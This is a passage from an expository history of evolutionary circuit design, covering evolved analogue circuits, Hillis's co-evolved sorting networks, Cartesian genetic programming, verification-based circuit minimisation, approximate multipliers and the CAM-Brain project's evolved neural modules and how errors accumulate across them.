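If the parts are known in advance, evolution may not be needed. *FUBOCO* (2021) builds operational amplifiers from functional blocks by enumerating thousands of structures and sizing them with equations. It criticises genetic methods for producing many redundant topologies and for relying on simulation. In slides from 2022, Graeb, a specialist in analogue design automation, also objected to the huge amount of simulation that evolutionary methods require, and recommended a library that engineers can inspect.

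Other researchers still evolve circuits from individual components. *SPECS* (Gençer, Uhlich and colleagues, 2026) adapts a neuroevolution method called NEAT to analogue circuits. Each candidate starts as one random component. Mutations add or remove components, split connections and rewire pins, and the software tries to avoid leaving dangling connections. It groups similar circuits into species, so that a new topology competes mainly with its relatives until the search has had time to adjust its component values. In the paper's trials, runs with a single species did worse on average.

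Each task was to evolve a computational circuit of the kind Koza had evolved in the 1990s, whose output voltage is the square, square root, cube or cube root of the input. A circuit succeeded if its output was close enough to the correct value at all 21 test voltages. Gençer and colleagues ran each task 50 times, with three million simulations per run, and compared their results with those published for ACID-MGE, the strongest earlier method.

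| Function | SPECS success rate | ACID-MGE success rate | Components in best SPECS circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 84% | 45 |
| Square root | 90% | 66% | 49 |
| Cube | 92% | 84% | 48 |
| Cube root | 100% | 22% | 48 |

ACID-MGE divides its genotype into parts that handle different sub-problems, so that useful pieces are easier to reuse. SPECS, which has no such division, was still more reliable. On tasks of this size, protecting new topologies and keeping the wiring valid apparently helped more than an encoding designed for reuse.

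The search has become far more dependable, but the tests do not address McConaghy and Gielen's objections. An output passes if its error is no more than 5% of the largest target value. For the squaring circuit the limit is about 3 millivolts, so a circuit that always output zero would pass at five of the 21 voltages tested. The simulations used one supply voltage, one load and the simulator's default transistors, without manufacturing variation. A winning circuit could therefore depend on perfectly matched transistors, as Layzell's oscillators depended on particular transistors.

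Gençer and colleagues tested only circuits made of resistors and one family of transistors. They leave amplifiers, filters and oscillators to future work, although they say the method would accept other components and fitness functions. They published the winning schematics, each with more than 40 components, so engineers can try to find out how the circuits work.

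## Adders, multipliers and sorting networks that must be exactly right

Digital circuits are hard to evolve because the search improves them gradually, but the finished circuit must be exactly right. A multiplier that gets one product wrong is broken, whereas an amplifier with a slight error may still be useful. However, engineers can often prove that a digital circuit is correct without understanding its design.

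### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network puts a fixed number of values in order. Its wires carry the values, and its comparators each compare the values on two wires and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The sequence of comparisons does not depend on the values, so engineers can build it directly into a chip. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) lists uses in graphics processors, FPGA systems and cryptographic protocols.

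Five comparators can sort four values. With wires numbered 0 to 3, the first two comparators compare wire 0 with wire 2 and wire 1 with wire 3. The next two compare 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. By then the smallest value is on wire 0 and the largest on wire 3, and the fifth comparator puts the values on wires 1 and 2 in order.

Finding the smallest network for 16 values is much harder. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found one with 65 comparators and conjectured that nobody could do better. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis applied an evolutionary algorithm to the problem in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990).

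| Year | Source of the 16-input network | Comparators |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Bose and Nelson | 65 |
| 1964 | Batcher; Floyd and Knuth | 63 |
| 1969 | Shapiro | 62 |
| 1969 | Green | 60 |
| 1990 | Hillis, evolving the networks only | 65 |
| 1990 | Hillis, evolving the tests as well | 61 |

Hillis ran the search on a Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors that his company had built, and kept a population of 65,536 networks. Each genotype held two versions of the list of comparators, as animals carry two copies of most genes. The network got one comparator where the versions agreed and both where they differed, so each network had 60 to 120 comparators. Most of the best human designs started with the same 32 comparators. Hillis gave these to every genotype at the start, so the search began with about half of a good network in place.

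In the first version, the computer scored each network on a random sample of tests and let the better half of the population breed. Progress usually stopped once a few imperfect designs had spread, because improving them meant first making them worse. The tests had also become too easy. Almost every network passed most of them, so the scores did little to separate better networks from worse ones.

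Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and its score was the number of those cases that the network at the same grid position failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design became common, tests that exposed the flaw spread through the parasite population and lowered that design's score. These runs did not get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network had 61 comparators.

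That was one more comparator than Green had needed by hand, and nobody has yet beaten Green's 60. Dobbelaere, in *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, puts the minimum for 16 inputs between 55 and 60 comparators. A later computer search also found a network with 60, and its last three layers are identical to Green's. According to *Optimal sorting networks*, nobody had proved the minimum for more than 12 inputs by August 2026.

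Evolution has done better on larger networks, which people have studied less. *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks* (Valsalam and Miikkulainen, 2013) used the symmetry of the problem to divide it into easier goals, then improved the results by evolution. Dobbelaere's evolutionary program, SorterHunter, has since produced the smallest known networks for every size from 18 to 29 inputs. In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), a language-model agent matched the record of 180 comparators for 31 inputs but did not beat it.

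### Tests that amount to a proof

By the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will correctly sort any values. A 16-input network can therefore be fully checked with 2^16, or 65,536, tests, instead of one for each of the about 21 trillion orders in which 16 different values can arrive.

The principle holds because a comparator responds only to which value is larger. Suppose a network wrongly puts a 7 ahead of a 4. If we replace every input of 5 or more with 1 and every smaller input with 0, the comparators will move these digits along the same routes as the original values, apart from swaps between equal digits, which make no difference. A 1 will therefore wrongly come out ahead of a 0. The same argument applies to any sorting mistake, so a network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will correctly sort any other input.

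The tests have to be complete. Without its fifth comparator, the four-value network above still sorts 14 of the 16 possible sequences of 0s and 1s, failing only on 0101 and 1010. Testing ten of the 16 sequences at random would miss both failures one time in eight.

A complete set of tests proves that a network works but does not show why. In *Close to the Singularity* (1995), Hillis described one of the sorting programs he had evolved as "an obscure, weird program" that he could not explain. In a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, he said he could see every line of such programs but could not say why the instructions sorted perfectly.

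When Hillis was asked how one could know that an evolved program would work, he answered that he tested it. He extended the argument to a program that flies an aeroplane. Passengers already trust a human pilot, who is the product of a similar process, and Hillis had more confidence in the pilot than in the aeroplane, which clever people had designed very precisely. But 65,536 tests are enough to check a 16-input sorting network for every possible input, whereas no set of tests covers every situation in flight. People also have long experience of how human pilots behave and would have none with a newly evolved program.

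### Cartesian genetic programming

Julian Miller developed a form of genetic programming for digital circuits and called it Cartesian because it arranges the parts of a program on a grid. Vasicek (2018), in *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming*, explains that Miller wanted a representation that described circuits better than Koza's trees and would not fill up with useless code.

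The genotype is a fixed-length list of whole numbers. Each gate, or node, is described by three numbers, two for the sources of its inputs and one for its type. Those sources can only be the circuit's inputs or nodes earlier in the list. The table describes a three-input majority-vote circuit, like the one in the opening example. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 stand for the circuit's inputs, and a final gene specifies node 7 as the source of the circuit's output. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 when they differ.

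| Node | First source | Second source | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | XOR |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | XOR |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | AND |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | AND |
| 7 | 0 | 6 | XOR |

Node 6 outputs 1 only when input 0 differs from both other inputs. Node 7 inverts input 0 in that case and copies it otherwise, so the circuit outputs the majority value. It uses four gates, because node 5's output is unused. The textbook version uses five, with an AND gate for each pair of inputs and two OR gates to combine the results.

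Mutation replaces a few numbers at random with other permitted ones. It can change node 5 without affecting the score, and a later mutation may connect that node to the output. In the usual version, an offspring replaces its parent if it scores at least as well, so these neutral changes can accumulate. The rule about earlier nodes also prevents loops like those in Thompson's tone detector. The output then depends only on the present inputs, so trying every combination of inputs tests the circuit completely.

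Vassilev, Job and Miller applied the method to multipliers in *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits* (2000). A 3-bit multiplier has six inputs and multiplies two numbers from 0 to 7. They evolved one with 23 two-input gates, compared with 30 in the best conventional design they knew of. Their count leaves out two inverters. Their 4-bit multiplier had 57 gates, compared with 64.

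Miller, Kalganova and colleagues proposed evolution as a "discovery engine" that would reveal new principles of circuit design. In *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits-Part I* (2000), Miller, Job and Vassilev inferred one principle from evolved adders, the ripple carry, but it was already known. Each stage of a ripple-carry adder adds one pair of digits and passes the carry to the next, as people do on paper. The efficient multipliers were harder to learn from, and the group found no modules in them for building larger circuits that were equally efficient.

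An engineer can still use a whole evolved multiplier as a module, because 256 tests cover every case for the 4-bit one. Four of them can make an 8-bit multiplier, just as people multiply two-digit numbers by multiplying single digits and adding the results. The four evolved multipliers need 228 gates and the adders that join them need 84, for a total of 312. A standard 8-bit multiplier, laid out like the 64-gate one, takes 320. Building the multiplier from four separate blocks adds 20 gates compared with the standard layout, which offsets most of the 28 gates that the evolved blocks save. The advantage therefore falls from 10.9% for the 4-bit multiplier to 2.5% for the 8-bit one.

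### Why evolved digital circuits stayed small

Every additional input doubles the number of cases to test. The last column assumes a computer that tests a billion cases per second.

| Multiplier | Inputs | Cases | Time to test one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 8 | 256 | Under a millionth of a second |
| 8-bit | 16 | 65,536 | Under a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 16-bit | 32 | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
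| 32-bit | 64 | 18 quintillion | More than 580 years |

A search that tried a million candidates for a 16-bit multiplier would take about 50 days.

Hillis could score sorting networks on a sample of test cases, but Vasicek reports that this fails for circuits evolved from individual gates. Omitting even one case creates a high risk that the search will produce a circuit that violates the specification. The score doesn't penalise a mistake on the omitted case, and the search can often save gates by making one.

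Larger circuits also make the search itself harder. If each of a new gate's two inputs can come from any of 100 sources and the gate can be any of four types, adding it multiplies the number of possible circuits by 40,000. Moving from a 4-bit to a 5-bit multiplier roughly doubles the number of gates and quadruples the time per test. In experiments, the search also needed more than 170 times as many candidates, so with the slower tests it took about 680 times as long.

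Many researchers concluded that long genotypes were the main cause of the problem. Vasicek is less sure, because nobody knows how the number of correct circuits grows with the number of possible ones. In one set of experiments, evolution produced a correct circuit with 28 inputs but failed to produce another with 23 inputs and fewer gates.

Scoring a circuit by the fraction of cases it gets right can mislead the search. A parity circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and a chain of 29 XOR gates does this for 30 inputs. A chain that leaves out even one input is right in exactly half of all cases, so a chain of 28 gates scores no better than a circuit that always outputs 0. Circuits with intermediate scores exist, but they tend to be more complicated than the correct one. With XOR gates available, the search got stuck on this problem, which an engineer can solve at once.

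*Promises and challenges of evolvable hardware*, a review by Yao and Higuchi (1999), described evolution as potentially an entirely new way to design complex circuits. But *Challenges of evolvable hardware*, by Haddow and Tyrrell (2011), concluded that researchers were still solving problems of the same size as 15 years earlier, and that the results seldom competed with ordinary designs. According to Vasicek, the largest circuit anyone had evolved directly had around 20 inputs and some tens of gates. Ordinary design tools already had to handle much larger circuits in 1985, when the first standard set of industrial test circuits had up to 207 inputs and 3,512 gates.

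Recent work suggests that exactness is also difficult for methods other than evolution. In *Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to set the gates of a circuit and repair it after damage. The resulting circuits for multiplying two 6-bit numbers got 84% of the output bits right on inputs held back from training, about the same as with ordinary gradient-based training. If errors in the 12 output bits were independent, only about one product in eight would be entirely correct. The researchers chose multiplication to study self-repair, not to build a practical multiplier.

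### Evolving a circuit in pieces

One remedy is to divide the problem, as Friedberg's group had done in 1959. The Norwegian researcher Jim Torresen did this in two ways to evolve multipliers. He evolved a separate circuit for each output or small group of outputs. He also divided the list of test cases, evolved a circuit for each part, and added a selector that picks the right circuit for each input.

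When a circuit is divided into pieces that are evolved separately, each piece is easier to evolve than the whole, and an engineer knows what it is for, even without knowing how it works. A decomposition method produced the 20-input circuit that stood as the record for the field's first two decades. But circuits for neighbouring digits of a product repeat much of the same computation, and separately evolved ones cannot share gates. Dividing the test cases by fixing some of the inputs doesn't help much with very large circuits either. Dividing a 64-input problem into pieces with 20 free inputs each would require fixing the other 44 inputs in every possible way, which gives 2^44, or about 18 trillion, pieces.

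Other researchers gave the search larger parts, such as whole adders, instead of single gates. One result was an image noise filter equivalent to more than 1,500 gates. McConaghy's library of analogue blocks follows the same approach.

In 2005, Sekanina and Bidlo evolved a program that can enlarge a sorting network any number of times. The program turned out to use insertion, a known method that adds one more value to a network that already sorts the rest. The method is easy to explain, and a person can prove that it works at every size, whereas exhaustive tests cover one size at a time.

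### Replacing the tests with a proof

Zdenek Vasicek and Lukáš Sekanina, at Brno University of Technology, found a way to avoid listing the cases. They start from a circuit that already works and use evolution to make it smaller. After each mutation, a program for formal verification checks whether the new circuit is equivalent to its parent:

1. The program connects both circuits to the same inputs and compares their outputs.
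2. It searches by logical deduction for an input on which the outputs differ.
3. If it finds one, the search discards the mutated circuit.
4. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent, and the search keeps the new one if it has no more gates than the old.

The check is usually fast because a mutation changes only a few gates, so the program has to compare only the outputs those gates can affect. Solvers for this kind of problem were already very efficient because chip designers use them to confirm that their tools have not changed what a circuit does.

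Vasicek reports that the first version, published in 2011, removed an average of 37.8% of the gates from circuits that the best conventional tools had produced. These circuits had up to 128 inputs and 1,408 gates. A later version starts with a quick simulation to reject obviously wrong candidates. On 100 real circuits, it removed an average of 34% of the gates in 15 minutes. The largest circuit, a controller for an audio chip, had 2,176 inputs and 16,158 gates.

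The search operator was still the standard one. The algorithm had to generate about 180 candidates for each acceptable circuit, so it spent about 99.5% of its time on useless circuits. Neutral mutations, which researchers had thought important for evolving circuits, gave no advantage. The smallest possible population, one parent and one offspring, worked best. Most of the improvement had come from checking circuits faster rather than from better evolutionary search.

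Critics objected that a search starting from a finished circuit does not design anything. Vasicek replied that conventional tools also start from a working description, which engineers have to write anyway. This is a good answer for someone who wants smaller circuits, but it changes the original claim for evolution, which was that nobody would need to know a solution in advance.

Vasicek and Sekanina also tried starting from random circuits. They described the desired function with a binary decision diagram, a chart that is followed by checking one input at a time until it gives the output, with repeated parts stored only once. This lets a computer calculate exactly how many cases a candidate gets wrong without testing each one. Checking a circuit with more than 40 inputs took a few milliseconds. In up to three hours per circuit, the search solved 12 of 16 problems with between 23 and 41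 inputs, and the evolved circuits had 48.7% fewer gates on average than those from conventional tools. However, the diagrams become unmanageably large for some functions, and multiplication is the standard example.

Much of the saving comes from evolution's effective use of XOR gates, which conventional tools use poorly. The majority-vote circuit above is a small example. Chip designers have still been slow to adopt the method because it takes longer than conventional tools and gives a different result each time. At first it also minimized only the number of gates, while designers care at least as much about speed and power consumption.

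### Circuits that may be slightly wrong

Hardware designers have been more receptive to evolved approximate circuits, which save gates and power by making small errors within a stated limit. For example, a 2-bit multiplier, which multiplies two numbers from 0 to 3, needs a fourth output bit only for 3 × 3 = 9. An exact circuit takes seven gates, but five are enough if the circuit may output 7 for 3 × 3, an error of 2 in one of the 16 possible input pairs.

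Evolution suits the task of designing approximate circuits because it already works by comparing imperfect circuits. Conventional tools start from a correct circuit and preserve its function, but an approximate circuit has no single correct version to preserve. In Vasicek and Sekanina's method, the user chooses how many gates the circuit may have, and the search looks for the smallest error at that size. Repeating the search for several sizes gives an engineer a range of multipliers to choose from.

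Researchers at Brno have since designed approximate multipliers for neural networks, approximate median filters for embedded systems, and approximate sorting networks with guaranteed error limits. Approximate multipliers suit neural networks because the networks perform very many multiplications and often tolerate small errors.

To combine approximate parts safely, an engineer has to know more than their typical error. Whenever the five-gate multiplier is wrong, its answer is too low, so its errors cannot cancel. The sum of 100 of its products can be as much as 200 too low. With evenly distributed inputs the average shortfall would be only 12.5, but it would be much larger in a program that often multiplied 3 by 3. A proven worst-case error for one multiplier gives a safe limit for the sum, although that limit may be too loose to be useful.

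### The limits of a proof

An engineer can put a formally verified circuit into a processor without knowing why it works. Layzell's oscillators could not have been verified this way, because nobody knew everything they depended on. The proof for a digital circuit assumes ideal gates, whose outputs are always 0 or 1. It applies to a real chip because the manufacturer makes gates that behave this way over a stated range of temperatures and voltages, and because designers use a clock. Thompson's detector had no clock, so a proof about ideal gates would have been little help in predicting its behavior.

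Even then, a proof covers only the properties that someone has specified. An equivalence proof covers a circuit's outputs but not its speed, and a circuit with fewer gates may be slower if its signals pass through more of them in a row. The 60-comparator network for 16 values takes ten steps, for instance, while Dobbelaere lists one with 61 comparators that takes nine. In a machine with time for only nine steps, the smaller network would not finish, even though it sorts every input correctly. Similarly, a proof that a cryptographic circuit calculates the right answer does not show that its power consumption conceals the key.

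Engineers can specify and check many of these other properties separately. Ganesan's agent redesigned a matrix-multiplication circuit to use 77.7% less energy per operation. Tests compared the new circuit's outputs with the original's bit by bit, and the energy figure came from a simulation of the chip, not a manufactured one.

The specification may also be wrong. In another of Ganesan's experiments, agents chose a problem, wrote the scoring program, audited it and checked the final result. In one run the score rewarded the wrong results, and none of the checks caught it. Sorting and multiplication are unusually safe in this respect, because the correct output is easy to state for every input. Nobody can write such a complete specification for a program that flies an aeroplane, so a proof could cover only selected properties, such as a limit on how steeply the aeroplane may bank.

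## The CAM-Brain project and its evolved neural modules

In 1993, at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, Hugo de Garis began the CAM-Brain project, which was meant to produce an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He planned to evolve thousands of small neural networks, called modules, each for its own task. People would then decide how to connect them.

The brain was to control a life-sized robot kitten over a radio link, according to Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*. In Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999), de Garis said that observers wouldn't need a PhD to appreciate that the kitten had a brain behind it. In the abstract of a talk, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he still promised a billion neurons on time. By December 1998 the figure had fallen to 40 million, and the machine the project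 eventually used had room for about 75 million. The project ended before anyone assembled the brain.

### Growing a network in a block of cells

Each module grew inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at each clock tick. Fixed rules determine a cell's new state from only its own current state and those of its neighbours. De Garis's early three-dimensional version needed more than 60,000 rules, far too many to build into a chip, so the team replaced it with a much simpler model called CoDi, short for "collect and distribute".

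A CoDi module is a cube of 24 by 24 by 24 cells, or 13,824 in all. In *An artificial brain* (2001), de Garis and Korkin describe how a network grows inside it:

1. The genotype specifies which cells are neurons. Each block of 12 cells has one possible position, so a module can have up to 1,152 neurons.
2. The genotype also gives every cell six growth bits, one per face. At the first tick, a blank cell touching a neuron becomes part of an axon if the neuron's bit on that face is 1, and part of a dendrite if it is 0. Axons carry signals away from a neuron and dendrites carry signals towards one.
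3. At each later tick, a blank cell next to a branch joins that branch if the growth bit on the touching face is 1.
4. After several hundred ticks, the branches have filled the space open to them and growth stops.

The finished network then processes signals, which are pulses. At each tick, a cell either sends a pulse or doesn't. A pulse travels along an axon, crosses into any dendrite the axon touches, and reaches another neuron. There it raises or lowers the neuron's counter by 1, depending on the genotype. When the counter exceeds a threshold, usually 2, the neuron resets it and sends a pulse along its axons.

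Pulses are awkward for specifying a leg's movement, so the team converted them into curves. Each pulse adds a short, fixed bump to the output, and overlapping bumps add up. If the bump has the values 1, 4, 9, 5 and −2, two pulses in a row produce 1, 5, 13, 14, 3 and −2. An engineer could draw the desired curve, and the fitness function would measure how far the module's output differed from it.

The genotype has 91,008 bits, about 50 times as many as Thompson's. Even so, many modules evolved in about 100 generations. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (2000), de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara suggest that so many different networks can do each task that the search soon finds one.

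### Evolving a module in seconds

Evolving one module took up to 69 minutes on CAM-8, a computer built at MIT for running cellular automata. At that rate, 10,000 modules would take about 500 days. Michael Korkin's company Genobyte, in Boulder, Colorado, therefore built the CAM-Brain Machine. Its 72 FPGAs, from the same Xilinx family as Thompson's, together held one module and updated every cell about nine million times a second. *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)* (de Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) reports that a run of 100 generations with a population of 100 took a few seconds.

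The machine used its FPGAs as ordinary clocked digital hardware. A module should therefore have behaved identically on any of these machines, without the hidden physical dependencies of Thompson's and Layzell's circuits.

The machine would store finished modules in memory, which had room for 64,640. "Evolutionary engineers" would choose each module's inputs and fitness function, and "brain architects" would decide which modules the brain needed and how to connect them. To run the brain, the machine would load one module at a time, feed it the saved outputs of up to 188 others, run it for 96 ticks and save its outputs.

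Sharing the hardware limited the speed. *CoDi Technique* (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999) gives a rate of 131 billion cell updates per second. A full brain would have 893 million cells, so each would update about 147 times a second. De Garis and colleagues had estimated that controlling a robot takes 50 to 100 ticks per module, 10 to 20 times a second, or at least 500 ticks a second. At 500 ticks a second, the machine could have run about 19,000 modules in real time, less than a third of its capacity.

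### The argument for black boxes

De Garis's confidence came from a simulated four-legged creature called LIZZY, which he had built for his doctorate. *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* describes how he evolved a separate neural network for each of LIZZY's behaviours: walking straight, turning left, turning right, pecking at food and mating. To switch behaviours, he fed the outputs of one network into the inputs of the next. He evolved other networks to detect signals from prey, mates and predators, and still others to choose a behaviour in response. He succeeded in evolving almost every network he tried.

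LIZZY shows that a small number of evolved networks can work together. It had no more than about a dozen, because each added network slowed the simulation. A single network controlled each behaviour. Its neurons also exchanged signals of 8 to 10 bits, compared with one bit in CoDi.

De Garis generalised from this success to what he called evolutionary engineering, the use of evolutionary algorithms to build complex systems. He expected future machines to have trillions of components, too many for anyone to design. But in an evolutionary search, it doesn't matter how complicated the candidates become as long as their scores keep rising. De Garis called this "complexity independence". Evolution could therefore produce modules that no one could have designed. Engineers could use these modules without understanding them, because a brain architect needs to know only a module's inputs and outputs.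 If a group of modules worked, it could become part of a larger group, and so on.

This is a better argument than trusting evolution to produce a mind. People would still divide the problem into parts, so they would know what each module was for, as with the multipliers Torresen evolved in pieces. De Garis also admitted that evolutionary engineering gave better engineering but worse science. He thought hardly anyone would care how a particular module worked when there were millions of them.

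The argument also made the project look feasible. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour of human thought per module, or 32,000 hours for 64,000 modules. If engineers had to understand how each module worked, the total would be far higher. Thompson and Layzell had needed a long investigation to explain most of one circuit with 32 essential cells.

### What the modules could do

Most of the published modules evolved in software simulations, before the machine was ready. Volunteers in Gdańsk helped Buller and colleagues by running hundreds of these searches on their home computers.

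| Module | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | Output 1s when exactly one of two inputs is on | 240 of 256 output bits correct |
| Timer | Output 30 zeros, 20 ones and 20 zeros | Perfect |
| Multiple timer | Produce a longer pattern of five blocks | Weighted score of 0.957 |
| Pattern detector | Respond strongly to one square wave and weakly to another | 48 more 1s for the first, over 90 ticks |
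| Line-motion detector | Respond strongly to a moving line and weakly to random dots | 35 more 1s for the line |
| Frequency-to-delay converter | Wait longer before responding to slower pulses | 0.974 on the examples used in evolution |
| Memory unit | Switch on after four pulses at one input and off after four at the other | Perfect on 32 new examples |

The scores understate how well some of these modules worked. Fifteen of the XOR module's 16 incorrect bits occurred at the start of a test, before the signals had reached the output. The multiple timer produced the right sequence of blocks but was three ticks late at the first change and one tick late at each later change.

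The line-motion detector is harder to judge. De Garis and colleagues considered it quite an achievement and compared it to cells in a cat's brain that respond to lines moving at a particular angle and speed, but they had no idea how it worked. The search tested only whether a module could distinguish one moving line from random dots. A module that responded to any complete row of lit cells, moving or not, could have scored just as well. The tests therefore do not establish that the module detects line motion, which is what the engineers wanted and named it for. A brain architect who read only the label might use the module to tell upward motion from downward, which nobody had tested.

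Modules also had limited capacity. When de Garis and Korkin tried to make one follow an arbitrary curve, its output matched the curve fairly well for a while and then drifted away from it. For longer movements, they planned to divide the curve into time slices and evolve a separate module for each slice.

Buller and colleagues conceded that critics could fairly ask what CoDi was good for. Other neural networks could already recognise handwriting and drive cars, while CoDi modules could convert a frequency into a delay or act as a one-bit memory. The researchers compared their position to that of the Wright brothers, whose first aeroplane was much less useful than a train. They believed CoDi would overtake its rivals because engineers could keep adding modules. This depended on the modules working together, which they had not yet tested.

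### How the project ended

Research with the real machine began in December 1999. In an email in February 2000, de Garis wrote that he had no experience yet of putting many modules together, and that working out how to do it was now his biggest challenge. That month he moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought its own machine for half a million dollars.

The only detailed account of what happened next is a bitter one by de Garis, which Broderick (2002) reposted to a mailing list as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. The machine arrived in the summer of 2000, but Starlab's building had poor air conditioning, and the power often failed when someone switched the machine on. It worked properly after the laboratory moved. By then de Garis's hardware partner and Starlab's chief executive were in dispute because Starlab had not paid the full price. The partner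 eventually switched the machine off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001, before the two sides had settled. De Garis had seen the machine running for about a month.

Money and a personal quarrel ended the work at Starlab, and the faults in the old building had nothing to do with evolved modules. But the project also had technical problems that more money might not have solved. De Garis, Buller and colleagues wrote in 2001 that individual modules had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them. The team had chosen one-bit signals so that the model would fit on the chips, which probably made good modules harder to evolve. In 2002 de Garis published a paper on a second-generation machine, titled *Evolvability limits*. Any new machine would also have needed a different design, because Xilinx had discontinued the chips.

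Publicity made the project look further along than it was. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, a magazine article, reports that Guinness World Records listed the machine as the world's most complex artificial brain, with 74.5 million neurons, but that figure is the machine's maximum capacity of 64,640 modules with 1,152 neurons each. The article also credits the machine's neural network for a kitten walking and jumping on Korkin's screen, but Korkin told the magazine that the genotype was the sequence of motor actions itself. A search over motor actions can produce a walking kitten without any neural modules, so the demonstration was not evidence that the modules could cooperate.

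### How errors accumulate

Because the project ended so early, it does not show whether the black-box argument would have worked. A simple calculation shows how good the modules would have had to be. Suppose that each module in a chain uses the output of the one before it, that each is right in 99% of cases, and that errors are independent. If a single error spoils the final answer, the chance that a chain of 100 modules is right is

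0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Each module is right in | 10 modules | 30 modules | 100 modules | 1,000 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of cases | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% of cases | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% of cases | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

De Garis and colleagues expected chains of 20 to 30 modules, so the third column is closest to their plan. However, each module could take signals from many others, so one decision by the kitten might depend on hundreds of modules even if no chain was longer than 30.

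The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. A later module may give the right answer despite a wrong input, and a robot that takes a bad step can correct it with the next one. Engineers can also have three independent modules do the same job and take a majority vote, which gives the right result in 99.97% of cases instead of 99%. With a perfect voting circuit at every stage, a chain of 100 such groups would be right about 97% of the time. This would triple the number of modules, and it would help less if the three had evolved on the same tests, because they might all go wrong on the same untested input.

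Engineers would also need to know how reliable each module was. The memory unit passed all 32 of its new tests, but a module that failed in 9% of cases would still pass 32 random tests about one time in 20. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, a module would have to pass about 30,000 tests in a row. At 1,000 ticks per test, the CAM-Brain Machine could have run all 30,000 in just over three seconds.

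### Inputs that were missing from the tests

Even 30,000 tests measure a module's reliability only for the kinds of input they include. Inside a brain, a module gets its inputs from other modules, and those inputs may be quite different from the ones in the tests.

De Garis and colleagues suggested starting with a system of a few dozen modules that would recognise capital letters. Some modules would detect features, such as lines meeting at a point, and logic modules would combine the results. The published XOR module is a logic module of this kind, and it evolved on just four pairs of inputs, all of them steady streams of 1s or 0s. But the published pattern detector's weak response is a pulse about every four ticks, not a steady stream of 0s. Nobody knows whether the XOR module would treat that as a 0, as a 1, or as neither. Both modules satisfied their fitness functions, yet an engineer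 could not predict what they would do when connected.

The memory unit, too, behaved unexpectedly. Buller and colleagues evolved it to respond to four pulses in a row, then found that it also responded to three, and almost correctly to two. They reported this as an interesting property, and it would be useful for some purposes. But an engineer who had read only the specification might connect the unit to a module that occasionally sent three pulses by accident, expecting them to have no effect.

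Timing could also cause problems. Both inputs to the XOR module started together in every test, but signals from two other modules could arrive several ticks apart. The machine also cleared all signals from a module between tests. De Garis and colleagues thought that without this clearing, pulses would almost certainly keep circulating after an input had stopped. In continuous use, the next input might arrive while those pulses were still circulating.

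Such unfamiliar inputs make the earlier calculation worse. Suppose each module is right in 99% of cases on inputs like those in its tests, but in only 80% on unfamiliar ones, and that a tenth of its inputs in the brain are unfamiliar. Its overall accuracy is then

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971

A chain of 100 modules would be right about 5% of the time instead of 37%, although each one would still score 99% when tested alone.

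Testing every possible input would solve the problem but is impractical, because a single input can carry 2^96 different patterns in 96 ticks, or about 8 × 10^28. Digital designers avoid the problem by restricting what can pass between parts. A logic gate turns a slightly low voltage back into a clean 1, so the next gate never receives the faulty signal. The CAM-Brain team could have similarly required every module to output one of a few standard patterns, with a simple hand-designed circuit at each connection to enforce this. The modules could then have remained black boxes, but the engineers would have had to specify the connections much more carefully than they could in half an hour per module.

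The team could also have evolved each module on the recorded outputs of the modules that would feed it. Each module took only seconds to evolve, so this would have been practical for a simple chain. Replacing an early module would change the inputs of every later one, but the machine could evolve a hundred replacements in a few minutes.

This approach would not work so simply for the kitten, because its connections formed loops. De Garis and colleagues planned to feed the state of all 23 motors back into the modules that controlled them. A module's inputs would then depend partly on its own earlier outputs, so nobody could record them before the module existed. By 2001 they planned to evolve the kitten's movements in a simulator and then evolve modules to reproduce the resulting curves. Such a module might match the curve for a normal step very closely, but its tests would never have included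 a stumble.

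## Experiments on evolving networks with separable parts

De Garis planned to evolve modules one at a time and have people connect them, but living things have modules that nobody assembled. *Evolution of Modularity* gives several examples. Parts of a protein keep working when biologists fuse them to another protein, bacteria follow a different chemical when someone swaps a receptor circuit, and changing certain genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. It also calls the typical products of genetic algorithms "a mess". Natural evolution and genetic algorithms both work by variation and selection, so something else must account for the difference. Several groups have looked for it by evolving small networks under different conditions.

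### Simon's two watchmakers

In *The architecture of complexity*, the American social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) argued that complex systems usually consist of parts within parts because such systems can arise much faster.

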